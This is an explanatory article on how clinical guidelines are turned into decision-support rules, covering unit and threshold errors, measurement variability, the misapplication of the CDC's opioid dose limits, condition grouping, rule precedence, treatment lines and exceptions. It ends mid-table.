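Unit errors are usually so large that somebody notices. The HbA1c cut-off for diabetes is 6.5%, or 48 mmol/mol in the newer unit, and a rule that compares results in mmol/mol with 6.5 will flag everyone as diabetic. Errors in opioid doses are harder to notice because the conversion factor can change. Between its 2016 and 2022 guidelines, the CDC raised the factor for hydromorphone from 4 to 5. A patient on 20 mg a day went from 80 to 100 morphine milligram equivalents (MME), past the cut-off of 90, although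 neither the dose nor the cut-off had changed.

The rule may also use the wrong reading. Blood pressure often differs between a person's arms, and doctors generally go by the higher reading. *Prevalence of interarm blood pressure difference is notably higher in women*, from a screening programme in Viborg, Denmark, reports that 55.0% of women reached 140/90 on the higher-reading arm and 40.5% on the lower. For men, the figures were 65.4% and 50.1%. Software that uses the last reading entered could miss about one in seven of the people screened if that reading came from the lower-reading arm.

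Many cut-offs also include a time period. The 1983 WHO and ISH guideline recommended drugs once the diastolic pressure had stayed above 95 for three months. A rule that kept the 95 but left out the three months would recommend treatment after one visit. In the Dutch rule, the record system sends the previous 12 months of laboratory results, so a kidney test from months ago can still affect which drug is recommended today. Timing also matters when adding up opioid doses. If a patient collects next month's tablets five days early and the software sums all overlapping prescriptions, the dose appears to double for five days.

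A guideline may have several cut-offs for one measurement, each for a different purpose. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) defined hypertension as 130/80 or more. They recommended drugs from that level only for people with cardiovascular disease or a ten-year risk of at least 10%, and from 140/90 for others. If an encoder uses the definition as the trigger for treatment, the system will advise drugs for a low-risk patient at 132/82, which the guideline doesn't recommend. Philip, Beaney and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines*, found that 88% of the guidelines they compared set the treatment target at the same figure as the diagnosis, so an encoder who assumes that the two match will usually be right.

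Finally, a number can be out of date. The definition of hypertension has moved several times, as Flacco and colleagues trace:

| Guideline | Hypertension means |
|---|---|
| WHO, 1978 | 160 or more systolic, or 95 or more diastolic |
| WHO and ISH, 1983 | 90 or more diastolic, whatever the systolic |
| WHO and ISH, 1993 to 2021 | 140 or more systolic, or 90 or more diastolic |
| ACC/AHA, 2017 | 130 or more systolic, or 80 or more diastolic |

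A blood pressure of 135/85 now counts as hypertension in the US but not under the WHO's definition. Of the 46 guidelines in Philip and colleagues' comparison that gave a figure, 44 used 140/90. The exceptions were Egypt, at 150/95, and the US. The guidelines agreed less on who counts as elderly, with starting ages of 55, 60, 65, 75 and 80. Someone who encodes a rule from another country may notice that its blood pressure limit is different but miss that its definition of "elderly" may also differ.

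### When a measurement falls near the cut-off

Measurements vary, and a patient close to a cut-off can land on either side of it by chance. Suppose a patient's true systolic pressure is T and that each reading differs from it by a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors follow the normal curve, the chance that the mean of n independent readings reaches a cut-off c is

P(high) = 1 − Φ( (c − T) / (σ/√n) )

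where Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Take a cut-off of 140 and a σ of 8. For a true pressure of 138, one reading is 2/8 = 0.25 standard deviations short of the cut-off, and the chance of a high result is 40%. Averaging three readings reduces the standard deviation to 8/√3 = 4.6, and the chance falls to 33%.

| True systolic pressure | High on one reading | High on the mean of three independent readings | High on the mean of three readings at one visit |
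|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| 138 | 40% | 33% | 39% |
| 142 | 60% | 67% | 61% |
| 148 | 84% | 96% | 86% |

Averaging readings greatly reduces the error for a patient whose true value is 132 but helps very little at 138. Reducing the error at 138 to 5% would take 44 independent readings, so no practical protocol will classify such patients reliably.

The last column drops the assumption that the errors are independent. If a patient is anxious or has just climbed the stairs, every reading that morning will be too high, and averaging can't remove an error that all the readings share. Mamun, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured a within-visit standard deviation of 3.47 mmHg in *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification*. If the total standard deviation is 8 mmHg, most of the error must come from differences between days,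 which gives the percentages in the table. So when a guideline asks for readings on separate days, three readings in ten minutes can't replace them. The 8 mmHg is an assumption, and a smaller value would reduce all the errors.

Mamun and colleagues applied the 140/90 cut-off in different ways to survey data from 9,275 adults in Bangladesh, each with three readings from one visit. On the first reading alone, 21.0% had raised blood pressure. On the mean of the second and third readings, the WHO's standard method for such surveys, 17.3% did. The average systolic pressure was only 1.2 mmHg lower with the second method, but 518 people (5.6%) changed class, 431 of them downwards. Of the people whose first reading was less than 5 mmHg over the cut-off, 46% dropped below it on the later readings, compared with 0.4% of those at least 20 mmHg over.

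First readings tend to run high, a systematic error that the formula above leaves out. Mamun and colleagues point out that the mean of the later readings isn't the true value either, so the 431 people can't all be counted as false alarms. The comparison still matters to an encoder, because if the guideline specifies repeated readings and the rule uses only the first, the rule will flag about a fifth more people than it should.

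### Graded cut-offs

Software that applies a blood pressure cut-off of 140 gives completely different advice at 139 and 140, although the two readings are physiologically almost the same. Sepehrvand, Ghaderi Pakdel and colleagues (2011), in *Practice guidelines and clinical risk assessment models*, call such limits arbitrary and argue for fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. A membership function assigns each value a degree of truth from 0 to 1. For high blood pressure, it might assign 0 up to 130 and 1 from 150 upwards, rising in a straight line in between, so that 138 is "high" to degree 0.4 and 142 to degree 0.6.

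*Making it possible to measure knowledge, experience and intuition* describes the method in four steps and applies it to a score for lung injury. The system converts each input into a degree, then combines the degrees with operators, for instance taking the smallest for "and". It then applies the result to the rule's conclusion and converts that back into a single output.

A graded scale suits measurements with error, since a misreading of 4 mmHg shifts the output from 0.4 to 0.6, where a sharp rule would change it from "no" to "yes". It also suits evidence that shows no clear threshold. Dowell and colleagues' experts could not identify a single safe dose of opioids, because the risk of overdose climbs steadily. Compared with doses below 20 MME a day, the risk was 1.9 to 4.6 times as high at 50 to 100 MME and 2.0 to 8.9 times as high at 100 or more. A graded scale can also combine doctors'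 opinions when they disagree about borderline patients, a reason given in the lung project.

A doctor either prescribes the drug or doesn't, so the software still needs a sharp cut-off somewhere. If it alerts at a degree of 0.5 or more, the function above puts the threshold at exactly 140, where it was before. The encoder has also had to invent two numbers, 130 and 150, that appear in no guideline. Even the lung project describes the degree of membership as subjective and dependent on the field. Graded output is also less faithful to the guideline. A committee that wrote 140 did not intend the advice for a patient at 138 to be four-tenths of the advice for a patient at 150, and a reviewer cannot look up what the output should be.

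A graded cut-off makes most sense where the guideline gives no exact number. Where it gives one, the encoder can keep it and have the software show the reading and its distance from the cut-off, and suggest measuring again when the reading is close. *Simplified hypertension screening methods across 60 countries* tested shortcuts of this kind on WHO survey data. Using a second reading whenever the first was 130–145 systolic or 80–95 diastolic was among the approaches that missed the fewest cases. Using one only when the first was 140/90 or more missed many, presumably because a repeat could then move people out of the high group but never into it. The better approach still missed between 1% of cases in Kuwait and 14% in Ecuador.

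### The CDC's opioid doses

The 2016 CDC opioid guideline shows that a lot can go wrong with a cut-off even when everyone copies the number correctly. Its fifth recommendation told clinicians to use the lowest effective dose, reassess benefits and risks before increasing to 50 MME a day or more, and either avoid increasing to 90 or more or "carefully justify" doing so. The guideline covered adults with chronic pain in primary care, outside cancer treatment and end-of-life care, and described its recommendations as voluntary.

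Legislators, insurers and pharmacies turned the figures into limits. According to *Toward Safer Opioid Prescribing in HIV care (TOWER)*, some states set strict maximum doses, a few as low as 30 MME. *Commercial and public payer opioid analgesic prescribing policies* compared eight US payers and found one with a daily limit of 45 MME, three with 50, and four with 90 or higher. The doses also became a measure of success for health plans, clinics and individual doctors, as *Primary care management of Long-Term opioid therapy* reports, and some patients were taken off high doses against their will.

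Written as rules, the two versions use the same threshold but have different conditions and actions. The guideline applies when a doctor is about to raise the dose to 90 or more, and its advice is to avoid the increase or justify it. A hard limit applies whenever the dose is 90 or more, and its action is to refuse.

| Patient | 2016 guideline | Hard limit at 90 MME |
|---|---|---|
| On 60 MME, doctor proposes 95 | Avoid, or justify carefully | Refuse |
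| On 40 MME, doctor proposes 55 | Reassess benefits and risks | No comment |
| On a steady 120 MME for years | Review the risks, offer a slow reduction | Refuse |
| On methadone for opioid addiction | Not covered | Refuse if the converted dose reaches 90 |

Misuse of the 90 MME cut-off was hardest on patients already taking a steady higher dose, such as 120 MME. In their 2019 reply, *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing*, Dowell, Haegerich and Chou wrote that the sentence about 90 MME did not suggest stopping opioids for people already on higher doses, yet others had used it to justify stopping them abruptly. They wrote that patients with years of exposure might need to reduce by only 10% a month. They also objected to applying the doses to people in treatment for addiction and to patients with cancer pain, and held that such policies were likely to cause harm.

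*CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that misapplication of the CDC's 2016 guideline contributed to harms including untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. It is hard to say how much of this harm came from the dose limits, because prescribing had been falling since 2012 and policies changed in many ways at once.

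The guideline was partly to blame for being misread. It put the figure of 90 in the recommendation itself and rated that recommendation "category A", which by the CDC's definition applies to everyone in the specified group. An insurer looking for something to program would find a number there, whereas the advice on slow reductions was in the supporting text.

The 2022 revision removes specific doses from the recommendations. The new wording warns against raising doses above levels "likely to yield diminishing returns", and the figures appear only in the notes that follow. *Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, by Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, explains that some public commenters wanted this change because specific doses too easily became inflexible standards, while others felt strongly that clinicians needed the numbers. The new wording is deliberately vague, so an encoder has to choose how to handle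 it. The software can show the supporting text and let the doctor judge, which the CDC seems to want, or it can use a figure from the notes or the old cut-off of 90.

CMS has kept the threshold of 90 as an alert for 2027. It tells insurers not to use the threshold as a prescribing limit, expects pharmacists to be able to override the alert, and exempts groups such as patients with cancer pain. This is much closer to the 2016 text than a refusal was, but the alert still fires on the total dose, even when nobody proposes to raise it.

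### Moving the cut-off on past records

When the encoder chose the cut-off, or the guideline's cut-off is ambiguous, a team can use a sensitivity analysis to find out how much the choice matters before the software goes live. The team runs the rule on past records with the chosen cut-off and again with a plausible alternative, then counts the patients whose recommendation changes.

For the Dutch rule, the team would compare GFR cut-offs of 30 and 15. The result can change only for patients with atrial fibrillation, a CHADS2 score of at least 2, a GFR between 15 and 30, and no other reason to avoid anticoagulants, which might be a handful in each practice. For the pancreatic rule, the team would try 6, 12 and 24 months as the limit for "new-onset" diabetes and count people aged 60 or over with weight loss whose only other finding is diabetes. People who also have back pain qualify whichever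 limit is used.

*Implications of Inaccurate Blood Pressure Measurement on Hypertension Prevalence* comes close to a published example. It used a Canadian health survey to recalculate the share of adults with hypertension as if the systolic readings had been too low. Subtracting 5 mmHg from every reading, which has the same effect as raising the cut-off by 5, lowered the share from 23.8% to 22.8%. Subtracting 10 lowered it to 22.2%. These small changes understate the cut-off's effect on untreated people, because the definition also counted anyone taking blood pressure drugs, whatever their reading. A rule meant to find new patients therefore needs to be tested on untreated people only. In the Bangladeshi data, using the later readings instead of the first reduced the number with hypertension by 15% when treated people counted automatically, and by 21% when the analysis left them out.

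Counting how many recommendations change when a cut-off moves shows which cut-offs need the experts' time, though not which value is right. If moving the period for new-onset diabetes from 6 to 24 months changes the advice for two patients in a practice of 10,000, the adviser's guess is good enough, unless the consequence for those two is serious. If it changes the advice for sixty, the encoder should take the question back to the guideline panel.

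The old cut-off also influenced which readings were entered in old records. A GP who measures a blood pressure of 142 may measure again and enter only the second, lower reading, but enters a first reading of 138 without repeating it. The records will then show too few patients just above 140, and an analysis will underestimate how many people are affected by changing any cut-off near there.

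## How conditions are combined and ordered

A rule with the right cut-offs can still give wrong advice if the encoder joins its conditions wrongly. NICE's pancreatic cancer recommendation has nine yes-or-no conditions: being 60 or over, having lost weight, and having each of the seven findings. These can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The rule should fire only when the first two conditions are true and the patient has at least one of the findings, which happens in 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations.

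### Grouping

Suppose the encoder types the conditions in the order of the NICE sentence and forgets the brackets round the seven findings:

```
age60 AND weight_loss AND diarrhoea OR back_pain OR abdominal_pain
      OR nausea OR vomiting OR constipation OR new_diabetes
```

In most programming languages "and" takes precedence over "or", much as multiplication does over addition. The computer therefore applies the age and weight-loss conditions only to diarrhoea, and any of the other six findings triggers the rule by itself. At least one of those six is present in 63 of their 64 combinations, and each of the 63 can occur with any of the eight combinations of age, weight loss and diarrhoea, which makes 504. The rule also fires for a patient of 60 or over with only weight loss and diarrhoea, so it fires on 505 of the 512 combinations. It misses no patient who meets the guideline, but 378 of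 those 505 combinations do not meet it, including a 25-year-old with back pain and a steady weight.

Other slips in the same line give very different results:

| How the encoder joins the conditions | Combinations on which the rule fires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Age and weight loss and (any finding) | 127 | Correct |
| The same without brackets | 505 | Back pain at any age is enough |
| Age and (weight loss or any finding) | 255 | At 60 or over, constipation alone is enough |
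| Age and weight loss and exactly one finding | 7 | No advice for a patient with both nausea and vomiting |
| Age and weight loss and all seven findings | 1 | Almost no advice for anyone |

A practice would quickly notice the version without brackets because it produces too many alerts. The versions in the last two rows are more dangerous because they produce too few, and a GP who sees few alerts for pancreatic cancer has no reason to be surprised. The "exactly one" version comes from reading "or" as "one or the other but not both", so it gives no alert for patients with two or more of the listed symptoms.

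Guidelines often use layout alone to show how conditions are grouped. In NICE's *Recommendations organised by site of cancer*, a recommendation on womb cancer for people of 55 and over has two branches. One is unexplained vaginal discharge plus any of three features, and the other is visible blood in the urine (haematuria) plus any of three blood results. Indented bullets make this clear on the web page. An encoder who pastes the text into a spreadsheet loses the indents and gets "report haematuria, or visible haematuria, and: low haemoglobin levels", from which the branches can't be recovered.

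Some sentences have no layout to show how their conditions are grouped. NICE recommends blood tests for myeloma in people of 60 and over with "persistent bone pain, particularly back pain, or unexplained fracture". The age limit almost certainly covers both the pain and the fracture, but the sentence could also be read as counting an unexplained fracture at any age. Encoders can sometimes check their grouping against a second version of the same advice. NICE also arranges its recommendations by symptom, and in that version abdominal pain with weight loss at 60 and over has its own row under pancreatic cancer, which needs no brackets, like the seven separate SWRL rules.

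Conditions that count things can go wrong in a less visible way. For people of 40 and over, NICE advises offering a chest X-ray to those with at least two of six unexplained symptoms, or at least one if they have ever smoked. An encoder might write the "at least two" part in SWRL like this:

```
hasFinding(?p, ?f), LungSymptom(?f),
hasFinding(?p, ?g), LungSymptom(?g)
```

The rule allows ?f and ?g to stand for the same cough, so one symptom satisfies it. The encoder has to add the atom differentFrom(?f, ?g), and even then two entries for a cough from two visits would count as two symptoms unless the rule also compares their types. Age, smoking and six symptoms make 256 combinations, and the faulty rule is wrong on only six, which are the people aged 40 and over who have never smoked and have a single symptom. But these patients include all those in that group who come to a surgery with just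 a cough or just tiredness, so the error would affect far more patients than the count suggests.

Grouping errors occur in real projects. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (Marcolino, Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes software for Brazilian clinics that treat people with warfarin, an anticoagulant whose dose needs frequent adjustment. Its 210 messages include 133 on interactions with other drugs and 70 on the dose. A physician, a pharmacist, a dentist and two medical students entered prepared cases by hand and compared the output with the planned decision tree. Most of the errors they found were misplaced parentheses, misplaced connectors (the "and" and "or" between conditions) and spelling mistakes. A misspelt drug name in a condition can stop the rule from ever firing.

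A sample rule in the article shows how easily this happens. It warns that the risk of bleeding can rise when a patient on warfarin reduces or stops carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. The printed rule opens a bracket before "dose reduction" or "treatment suspension" and never closes it. This may be only a printing error, but losing the bracket in code would separate "treatment suspension" from the two drug names, and the warning would appear whenever a patient stopped any medicine.

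These tests were well suited to finding misplaced brackets, because the testers knew what the decision tree required. If the team had misread a guideline while drawing the tree, software that matched the tree would still have passed. Marcolino and colleagues' result therefore describes coding errors, and misreadings of the guideline could have been just as common.

### When two rules apply to the same patient

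The recommendation just before the one on CT scans advises GPs to refer people of 40 and over who have jaundice on a suspected cancer pathway. A man of 65 with jaundice, weight loss and back pain meets the conditions of both. What the software tells his GP depends on how it handles several matching rules:

| Policy | Setting | Advice on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| First match wins | Jaundice rule comes first in the file | Refer |
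| First match wins | CT rule comes first in the file | Consider an urgent CT scan |
| Highest priority wins | Stronger wording has priority | Refer |
| Highest priority wins | The rule with more conditions has priority | Consider an urgent CT scan |
| All matches fire | None needed | Both |

Under "first match wins", the software goes down the list and stops at the first rule whose conditions hold, so reordering the file, for example by sorting it alphabetically, could change the advice even if no rule is edited. Under "highest priority wins", the encoder has to decide where the priorities come from. Aalto University's *A Semantic Web Primer*, a set of lecture slides, gives three usual sources: higher authority, recency and specificity. Authority and recency don't settle this case, because the same committee wrote both recommendations and both are dated 2015. Specificity doesn't settle it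 either, because it works when one rule covers a subset of the other's patients, like an exception to a general rule, and here each rule covers people the other leaves out.

NICE does not state that either recommendation overrides the other, so showing both is the most literal encoding. Showing only "consider an urgent CT scan" clearly misrepresents the guideline, because the GP would see the weaker advice but not the referral recommendation.

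Different groups of rules need different policies for cases where several rules match. A woman of 65 with unexplained weight loss and abdominal pain qualifies for both the pancreatic CT scan and the stool test that NICE recommends before referral for bowel cancer. The tests look for different diseases, so software that stopped at the first matching rule would wrongly omit one. But a patient should have only one blood pressure grade, and software that fired every matching rule could assign two.

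In Decision Model and Notation, an industry standard for decision tables, each table has a "hit policy" that determines what happens when several rules match. WHO's *Decision-support logic*, a draft set of tables for HIV care, uses the policy "Rule order" to work out a patient's clinical stage from 1 to 4. Every matching rule returns its result, in the order of the table. A patient with shingles (stage 2) and tuberculosis of the lungs (stage 3) matches two rows, and each row sets the stage. The table lists stage 1 at the top and stage 4 at the bottom, so if each result overwrites the one before, the patient ends at stage 3, which is correct because the most advanced condition decides the stage. However, the rule numbers run the other way, from 62 at the top down into the 20s. A programmer who loaded the rules in numerical order, with the same overwriting, would leave the patient at stage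 2.

The draft also has problems in a table on screening for tuberculosis. One row advises a blood test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, for anyone with symptoms, and the next two rows give advice based on the result. The row advising the test has no condition that the test is still outstanding, so it matches again after the result arrives and advises the same test again. The two result rows are also reversed, treating 5 mg/L or less as a positive screen and anything higher as negative, while the notes beside them describe values above 5 as abnormal.

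SWRL rules have neither a priority order nor a way for one rule to exclude another, as Alcaraz Calero, Muñoz Ortega and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Non-Monotonic Expressiveness Extension on the Semantic Web Rule Language*. SWRL is also monotonic, so adding facts never withdraws a conclusion. Once the CT rule has concluded that the patient should get its advice, the jaundice rule can't withdraw that conclusion. Documentation from DAML (2003), the research programme that hosted the early work on SWRL, mentions handling conflicts by priority only as a possible extension. Alcaraz Calero and colleagues built such an extension, with operators for priority and exclusion, and tried it on call forwarding in an office building. A guideline written with these operators would not run in ordinary SWRL tools.

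The encoder therefore has to write the precedence into the conditions. If C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ are the conditions of n rules in order of precedence, the version of rule i that works in any order is

Cᵢ ∧ ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Cᵢ₋₁

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the team decides that referral should replace the scan, it adds "does not have jaundice" to the CT rule. There is no need to repeat the age limit of 40, because everyone the CT rule covers is at least 60. The two rules can no longer both match, so all three policies give the same advice.

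This makes the rules safer to move between systems, but longer. Adding a rule at the top of the list requires changing every rule below it. As with the ultrasound fallback, SWRL also needs the record to state explicitly that the patient has no jaundice, which GPs often don't enter. Because NICE didn't state that the referral replaces the scan, the team's decision to treat it that way belongs in its log with the other additions.

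### Lines of treatment

Drug guidelines often recommend treatments in a sequence, with a second drug for patients in whom the first has failed. Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010), in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, worked on encoding such sequences for the French ASTI project. Their part of ASTI checks a prescription as the doctor writes it and comments only if the prescription departs from the guideline. Their example recommendation, for early type 2 diabetes, is metformin as first-line treatment and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor (AGI), which slows the digestion of starch, as second-line.

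The patient may be at the first or second line, and the doctor may propose metformin, an AGI or something else, so this single recommendation covers six situations:

| | Doctor proposes metformin | Doctor proposes an AGI | Doctor proposes another drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient at first line | Accept | Criticise: an AGI is a second-line drug; metformin comes first | Criticise: the drug is not recommended; metformin comes first |
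| Patient at second line | Accept | Accept | Criticise: the drug is not recommended; metformin is first-line and an AGI second-line |

Three of the six cases lead to a criticism, each different. Metformin is the remedy for both criticisms in the top row, but a doctor who proposed an AGI needs to know that it is a recommended drug at the wrong stage. Earlier versions of ASTI worked out the set of recommended drugs and raised an alert if the prescription wasn't in it. This caught departures from the guideline, but the doctor would learn only that metformin was recommended.

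Splitting the recommendation into two rules, one for each drug, loses part of its meaning. "Prescribe metformin as first-line treatment" works as a separate rule, but "prescribe an AGI as second-line treatment" does not. "Second-line" here means that metformin is unsuitable or has failed, and a rule that never mentions metformin can't express that. If the encoder drops "second-line", the software recommends an AGI for newly diagnosed patients. If the encoder keeps it and has the software flag any other second-line treatment, the software will flag metformin at a new dose, which the guideline accepts.

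Lamy and colleagues therefore keep the lines together and calculate the patient's stage from past treatment. A treatment has failed if it was ineffective or the patient tolerated it poorly. Their definitions amount to this formula:

stage = min(m + 1, N)

where N is the number of lines in the recommendation and m is the highest line from which a treatment has failed, or 0 if none has. With two lines, a patient who has had no failed treatment is at stage 1, and one for whom metformin didn't work is at stage 2. The software criticises any proposal from a line beyond the patient's stage, counting all other drugs as line N + 1. A recommendation with N lines thus has N(N + 1) situations, and half of them, N(N + 1)/2, need a criticism. Four lines already need ten, which is a lot to write by hand without a slip.

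Lines of treatment can also overlap. If simvastatin or pravastatin is first-line and any statin is second-line, simvastatin belongs to both. Without a further condition, the software would criticise simvastatin as a second-line drug prescribed too early. Each generated rule therefore requires that the proposed drug not belong to an earlier line, the same exclusion as in the formula for precedence. ASTI fires every matching rule and joins the criticisms into one text, so it relies on such conditions to keep contradictory comments out of that text.

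The stage formula covers patients for whom metformin has failed but misses those who can never take it. A patient with a contraindication to metformin has no failed treatment and so stays at stage 1, where the only recommended drug is ruled out. In a separate step, ASTI relaxes the rules if no recommended drug is left, accepting second-line drugs, then third-line drugs, and so on. If no drug remains even then, the guideline has no recommendation for that patient.

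An algorithm generates the rules, so the person encoding a guideline never handles the exclusions. Across five French guidelines, 130 recommendations became 403 rules, including some based on general medical knowledge that guidelines leave unstated. The system passed all of the team's own test cases. A mistake in the algorithm would affect every guideline, but the team would have to correct it only once.

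Some guidelines include the order of treatments in the wording of a recommendation. In its pancreatic cancer guideline, NICE advises clinicians to consider gemcitabine-based chemotherapy as second-line treatment for patients whose cancer has progressed after first-line FOLFIRINOX, a combination of four drugs. Because the recommendation includes both the earlier treatment and its outcome, an encoder can turn it into a separate rule without losing any of its meaning.

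### Order in time

The same guideline advises clinicians to offer people with obstructive jaundice and suspected pancreatic cancer "a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct". Pancreatic Cancer UK's *NICE guideline 1*, a charity's explanation for patients, explains that the cancer is easier to diagnose on a scan taken before treatment for the jaundice. A simple encoding, "if the patient has obstructive jaundice and suspected pancreatic cancer, offer the scan", omits the order, so a hospital could follow it while booking the drainage for tomorrow and the scan for next week.

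To keep the word "before", the software has to know about two events and which comes first, and it has to run at two different moments:

```
WHEN  a clinician records suspected pancreatic cancer
IF    the patient has obstructive jaundice
AND   the patient has not had the scan
AND   nobody has drained the bile duct
THEN  offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan

WHEN  a clinician orders drainage of the bile duct
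IF    the patient has suspected pancreatic cancer
AND   the patient has not had the scan
THEN  warn that the scan should come first
```

The second rule does the most to ensure that the scan comes before drainage, though the guideline doesn't list it as a separate recommendation. It should warn rather than block, since an infected bile duct may need draining at once. The encoder also has to decide what the system should do if the duct has already been drained. The advice to scan before drainage no longer applies then, but the guideline separately recommends offering the scan to people with newly diagnosed pancreatic cancer who haven't had one. When Gupta and colleagues had a language model encode this guideline, the model consistently failed to treat drainage as a separate action.

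Words such as "still" and "other" elsewhere in the guideline also refer back to an earlier step. The next recommendation begins "If the diagnosis is still unclear" and then covers further imaging or a tissue sample. If it were encoded without the recommendation before it, the rule would fire before the CT scan, when every diagnosis is unclear. For people with pancreatic cysts, NICE recommends either a CT scan or a type of MRI scan and then, if doctors need more information, "the other one". Encoding this takes two rules, one for patients who have had the CT and one for those who have had the MRI.

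### From prose to flowchart to rules

Many teams draw a flowchart before they write any rules. Because a flowchart's questions are in sequence, a faulty condition can go unnoticed until someone separates the branches. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* gives an example for diagnosing high blood pressure. As the article describes the chart, a reading above 140 systolic or above 90 diastolic leads to home monitoring, 130–139 or 85–89 is "high-normal", and below 130 or 85 is normal. A reading of 150/80 fits both the home-monitoring branch and the normal branch. This does no harm on the chart, because the reader comes to the home-monitoring branch first and never reaches the normal one.

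The project then gave each branch its own row in a table of 296 rules, and its services can return any number of advice cards at once. If the rows kept the article's wording, the software would advise home monitoring for this patient and also call the pressure normal. Changing "or" to "and" in the normal branch fixes this by requiring both numbers to be low. A reading of 150/87 would still fit both "high" and "high-normal", so the high-normal branch must also explicitly exclude high readings.

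Errors also arise while someone is drawing the chart. In *Interpreting procedures from descriptive guidelines* (2006), Peleg, Gutnik and colleagues followed a medical expert at the American College of Physicians who was turning narrative guidelines into clinical algorithms. They compared the successive versions, identified the errors introduced at each stage and looked for patterns. They sorted the errors using a scheme from software engineering that Knuth had described in *The Errors of TeX* (1989), where he divided more than 850 changes to his typesetting program, logged over ten years, into fifteen categories.

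A case study of one expert can't establish how often such errors occur, but it does show that they can begin before any programmer is involved, in work by someone who knows the medicine well. Peleg and colleagues could trace each error to a stage only because the intermediate drafts still existed. An encoding team that overwrites its flowchart at every revision may later find a wrong "or" in the code and be unable to tell whether it came from the programmer, the person who drew the flowchart or the guideline.

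## Exceptions and missing information

A rule with its conditions in the right groups and the right order can still fire for patients it should leave out. An exception is a condition that takes some patients out of a rule that would otherwise cover them. If C stands for the rule's conditions, E for the exception and A for the advice, the rule has the form

C ∧ ¬E → A

If the encoder omits E, patients who meet both C and E get advice that the guideline's authors didn't intend for them. If the encoder replaces E with something broader, E′, patients who meet C and E′ but not E get no advice, although the guideline covers them. An exception that is too broad is harder to notice than an omitted one, just as grouping errors are harder to notice when they produce too few alerts.

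### Where exceptions come from

Exceptions that the guideline's authors wrote down are the easiest to encode, but even these can get lost. Lamy, Mouazer and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive questionnaires for facilitating patient data entry in clinical decision support systems*, describe ABiMed, software that encodes the STOPP/START checklist for French pharmacists who review older people's medicines. One criterion advises stopping antipsychotics, "other than quetiapine or clozapine", in people with parkinsonism (tremor, stiffness and slow movement) or Lewy body disease, a related form of dementia. The formal version in the article is:

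antipsychotic ∧ (parkinsonism ∨ Lewy body disease) → stop antipsychotic

The encoded rule doesn't mention the two permitted drugs. The encoders may have left them off the list of antipsychotics, which would keep the advice correct, but a reviewer would have to check that list to find out. If the list includes them, the software will advise a pharmacist to stop drugs that the checklist allows.

Other exceptions are missing from the text because every clinician knows them. Another criterion in the same checklist recommends starting fibre supplements for people with diverticulosis (small pouches in the bowel wall) and a history of constipation. ABiMed's rule adds the condition that the patient isn't already taking fibre. A pharmacist would assume this, but without the condition the software would advise starting fibre at every review.

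The ASTI project collected assumed knowledge of this kind systematically, because software that criticises prescriptions has to know which departures from a guideline are ordinary good practice. Lamy and colleagues wrote eight generic recommendations to cover this. Each had to be independent of any one guideline, apply to at least three of the project's sets of rules, and seem likely to apply to others. The team then counted the exceptions among the 113 treatments and 43 drug classes in its guidelines:

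| Generic recommendation | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Continue a recommended treatment that works and that the patient tolerates | 12 of 113 treatments |
| If a treatment doesn't work, the doctor can raise the dose | 2 of 113 treatments |
| If a treatment works too strongly, the doctor can lower the dose | None |
| If the patient tolerates a drug poorly, the doctor can lower the dose | 1 of 43 classes |
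| Don't repeat a treatment that recently failed to work | 15 of 113 treatments |
| Don't repeat a drug that the patient couldn't tolerate | None |
| If a treatment neither works nor agrees with the patient, follow the advice for poor tolerance | None |
| Don't combine two drugs of the same class | 6 of 43 classes |

Suppose metformin controls a patient's glucose but gives her diarrhoea, and her doctor halves the dose. Software with only a rule to continue effective treatments would flag the change. ASTI's rule against changing an effective treatment therefore applies only if the patient tolerates it, and a separate rule flags only increases in the dose of a poorly tolerated drug.

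Some of these defaults need exceptions. Lowering the dose doesn't work for bupropion, a drug that helps people stop smoking, because it is effective only within a narrow range of doses. The advice to continue a successful treatment doesn't apply to the whole guideline on tobacco, because the doctor can end the treatment once the patient has stopped smoking. That guideline's 12 treatments probably account for the 12 exceptions in the table.

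Writing the defaults in a separate list lets a reviewer dispute one without searching through hundreds of rules. It also shows which choices were the encoder's own. For example, the team interpreted "recently" as three years in the rule about failed treatments. They set a limit because a drug that once failed might work after the patient's weight has changed substantially, but no guideline gives the three-year figure. The eight defaults come from five French guidelines on cardiovascular risk, so an encoder in another field would have to check each one again.

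A third group of exceptions depends on facts that aren't in the patient's record. Trafton and colleagues found that a good decision about opioids depends on the patient's goals, preferences and daily functioning, which a doctor can learn efficiently only by talking to the patient. Current severity is also missing, because an old diagnosis doesn't show how ill somebody is today. ATHENA-Opioid Therapy therefore displays a warning about the diagnosis and prompts the clinician to assess the patient's present state. Sometimes the fact doesn't exist yet. The French guideline on atrial fibrillation distinguishes types of the condition partly by whether it recurs within the next seven days, which nobody can know when writing the first prescription. The ASTI team left that variable out and accepted that its rules would be incomplete.

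Encoders are often tempted to use a substitute from the record. *Lung Cancer Assistant* (Sesen, Peake and colleagues, 2014) encoded guidelines that recommend surgery for "operable" patients, but its database didn't contain everything that surgeons consider, so it used a rating of how active the patient can be and whether the patient has heart disease. This substitute could rule out an active patient with mild, well-controlled heart disease who may be fit for surgery. The opioid team made a similar substitution when it advised against opioids for patients who lived more than 200 miles from the clinic. It dropped the advice when the guideline's authors pointed out that such patients may still have continuous care.

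### Patients with cancer in the opioid system

The opioid team's first version applied an exception too broadly by excluding every patient with a cancer diagnosis. The guideline's exception depends on the cause of the pain, but the software checked the patient's list of diagnoses. Medical records include diagnoses but rarely state the cause of pain in a form that software can use.

| Patient | Guideline | First version | Revised version |
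|---|---|---|---|
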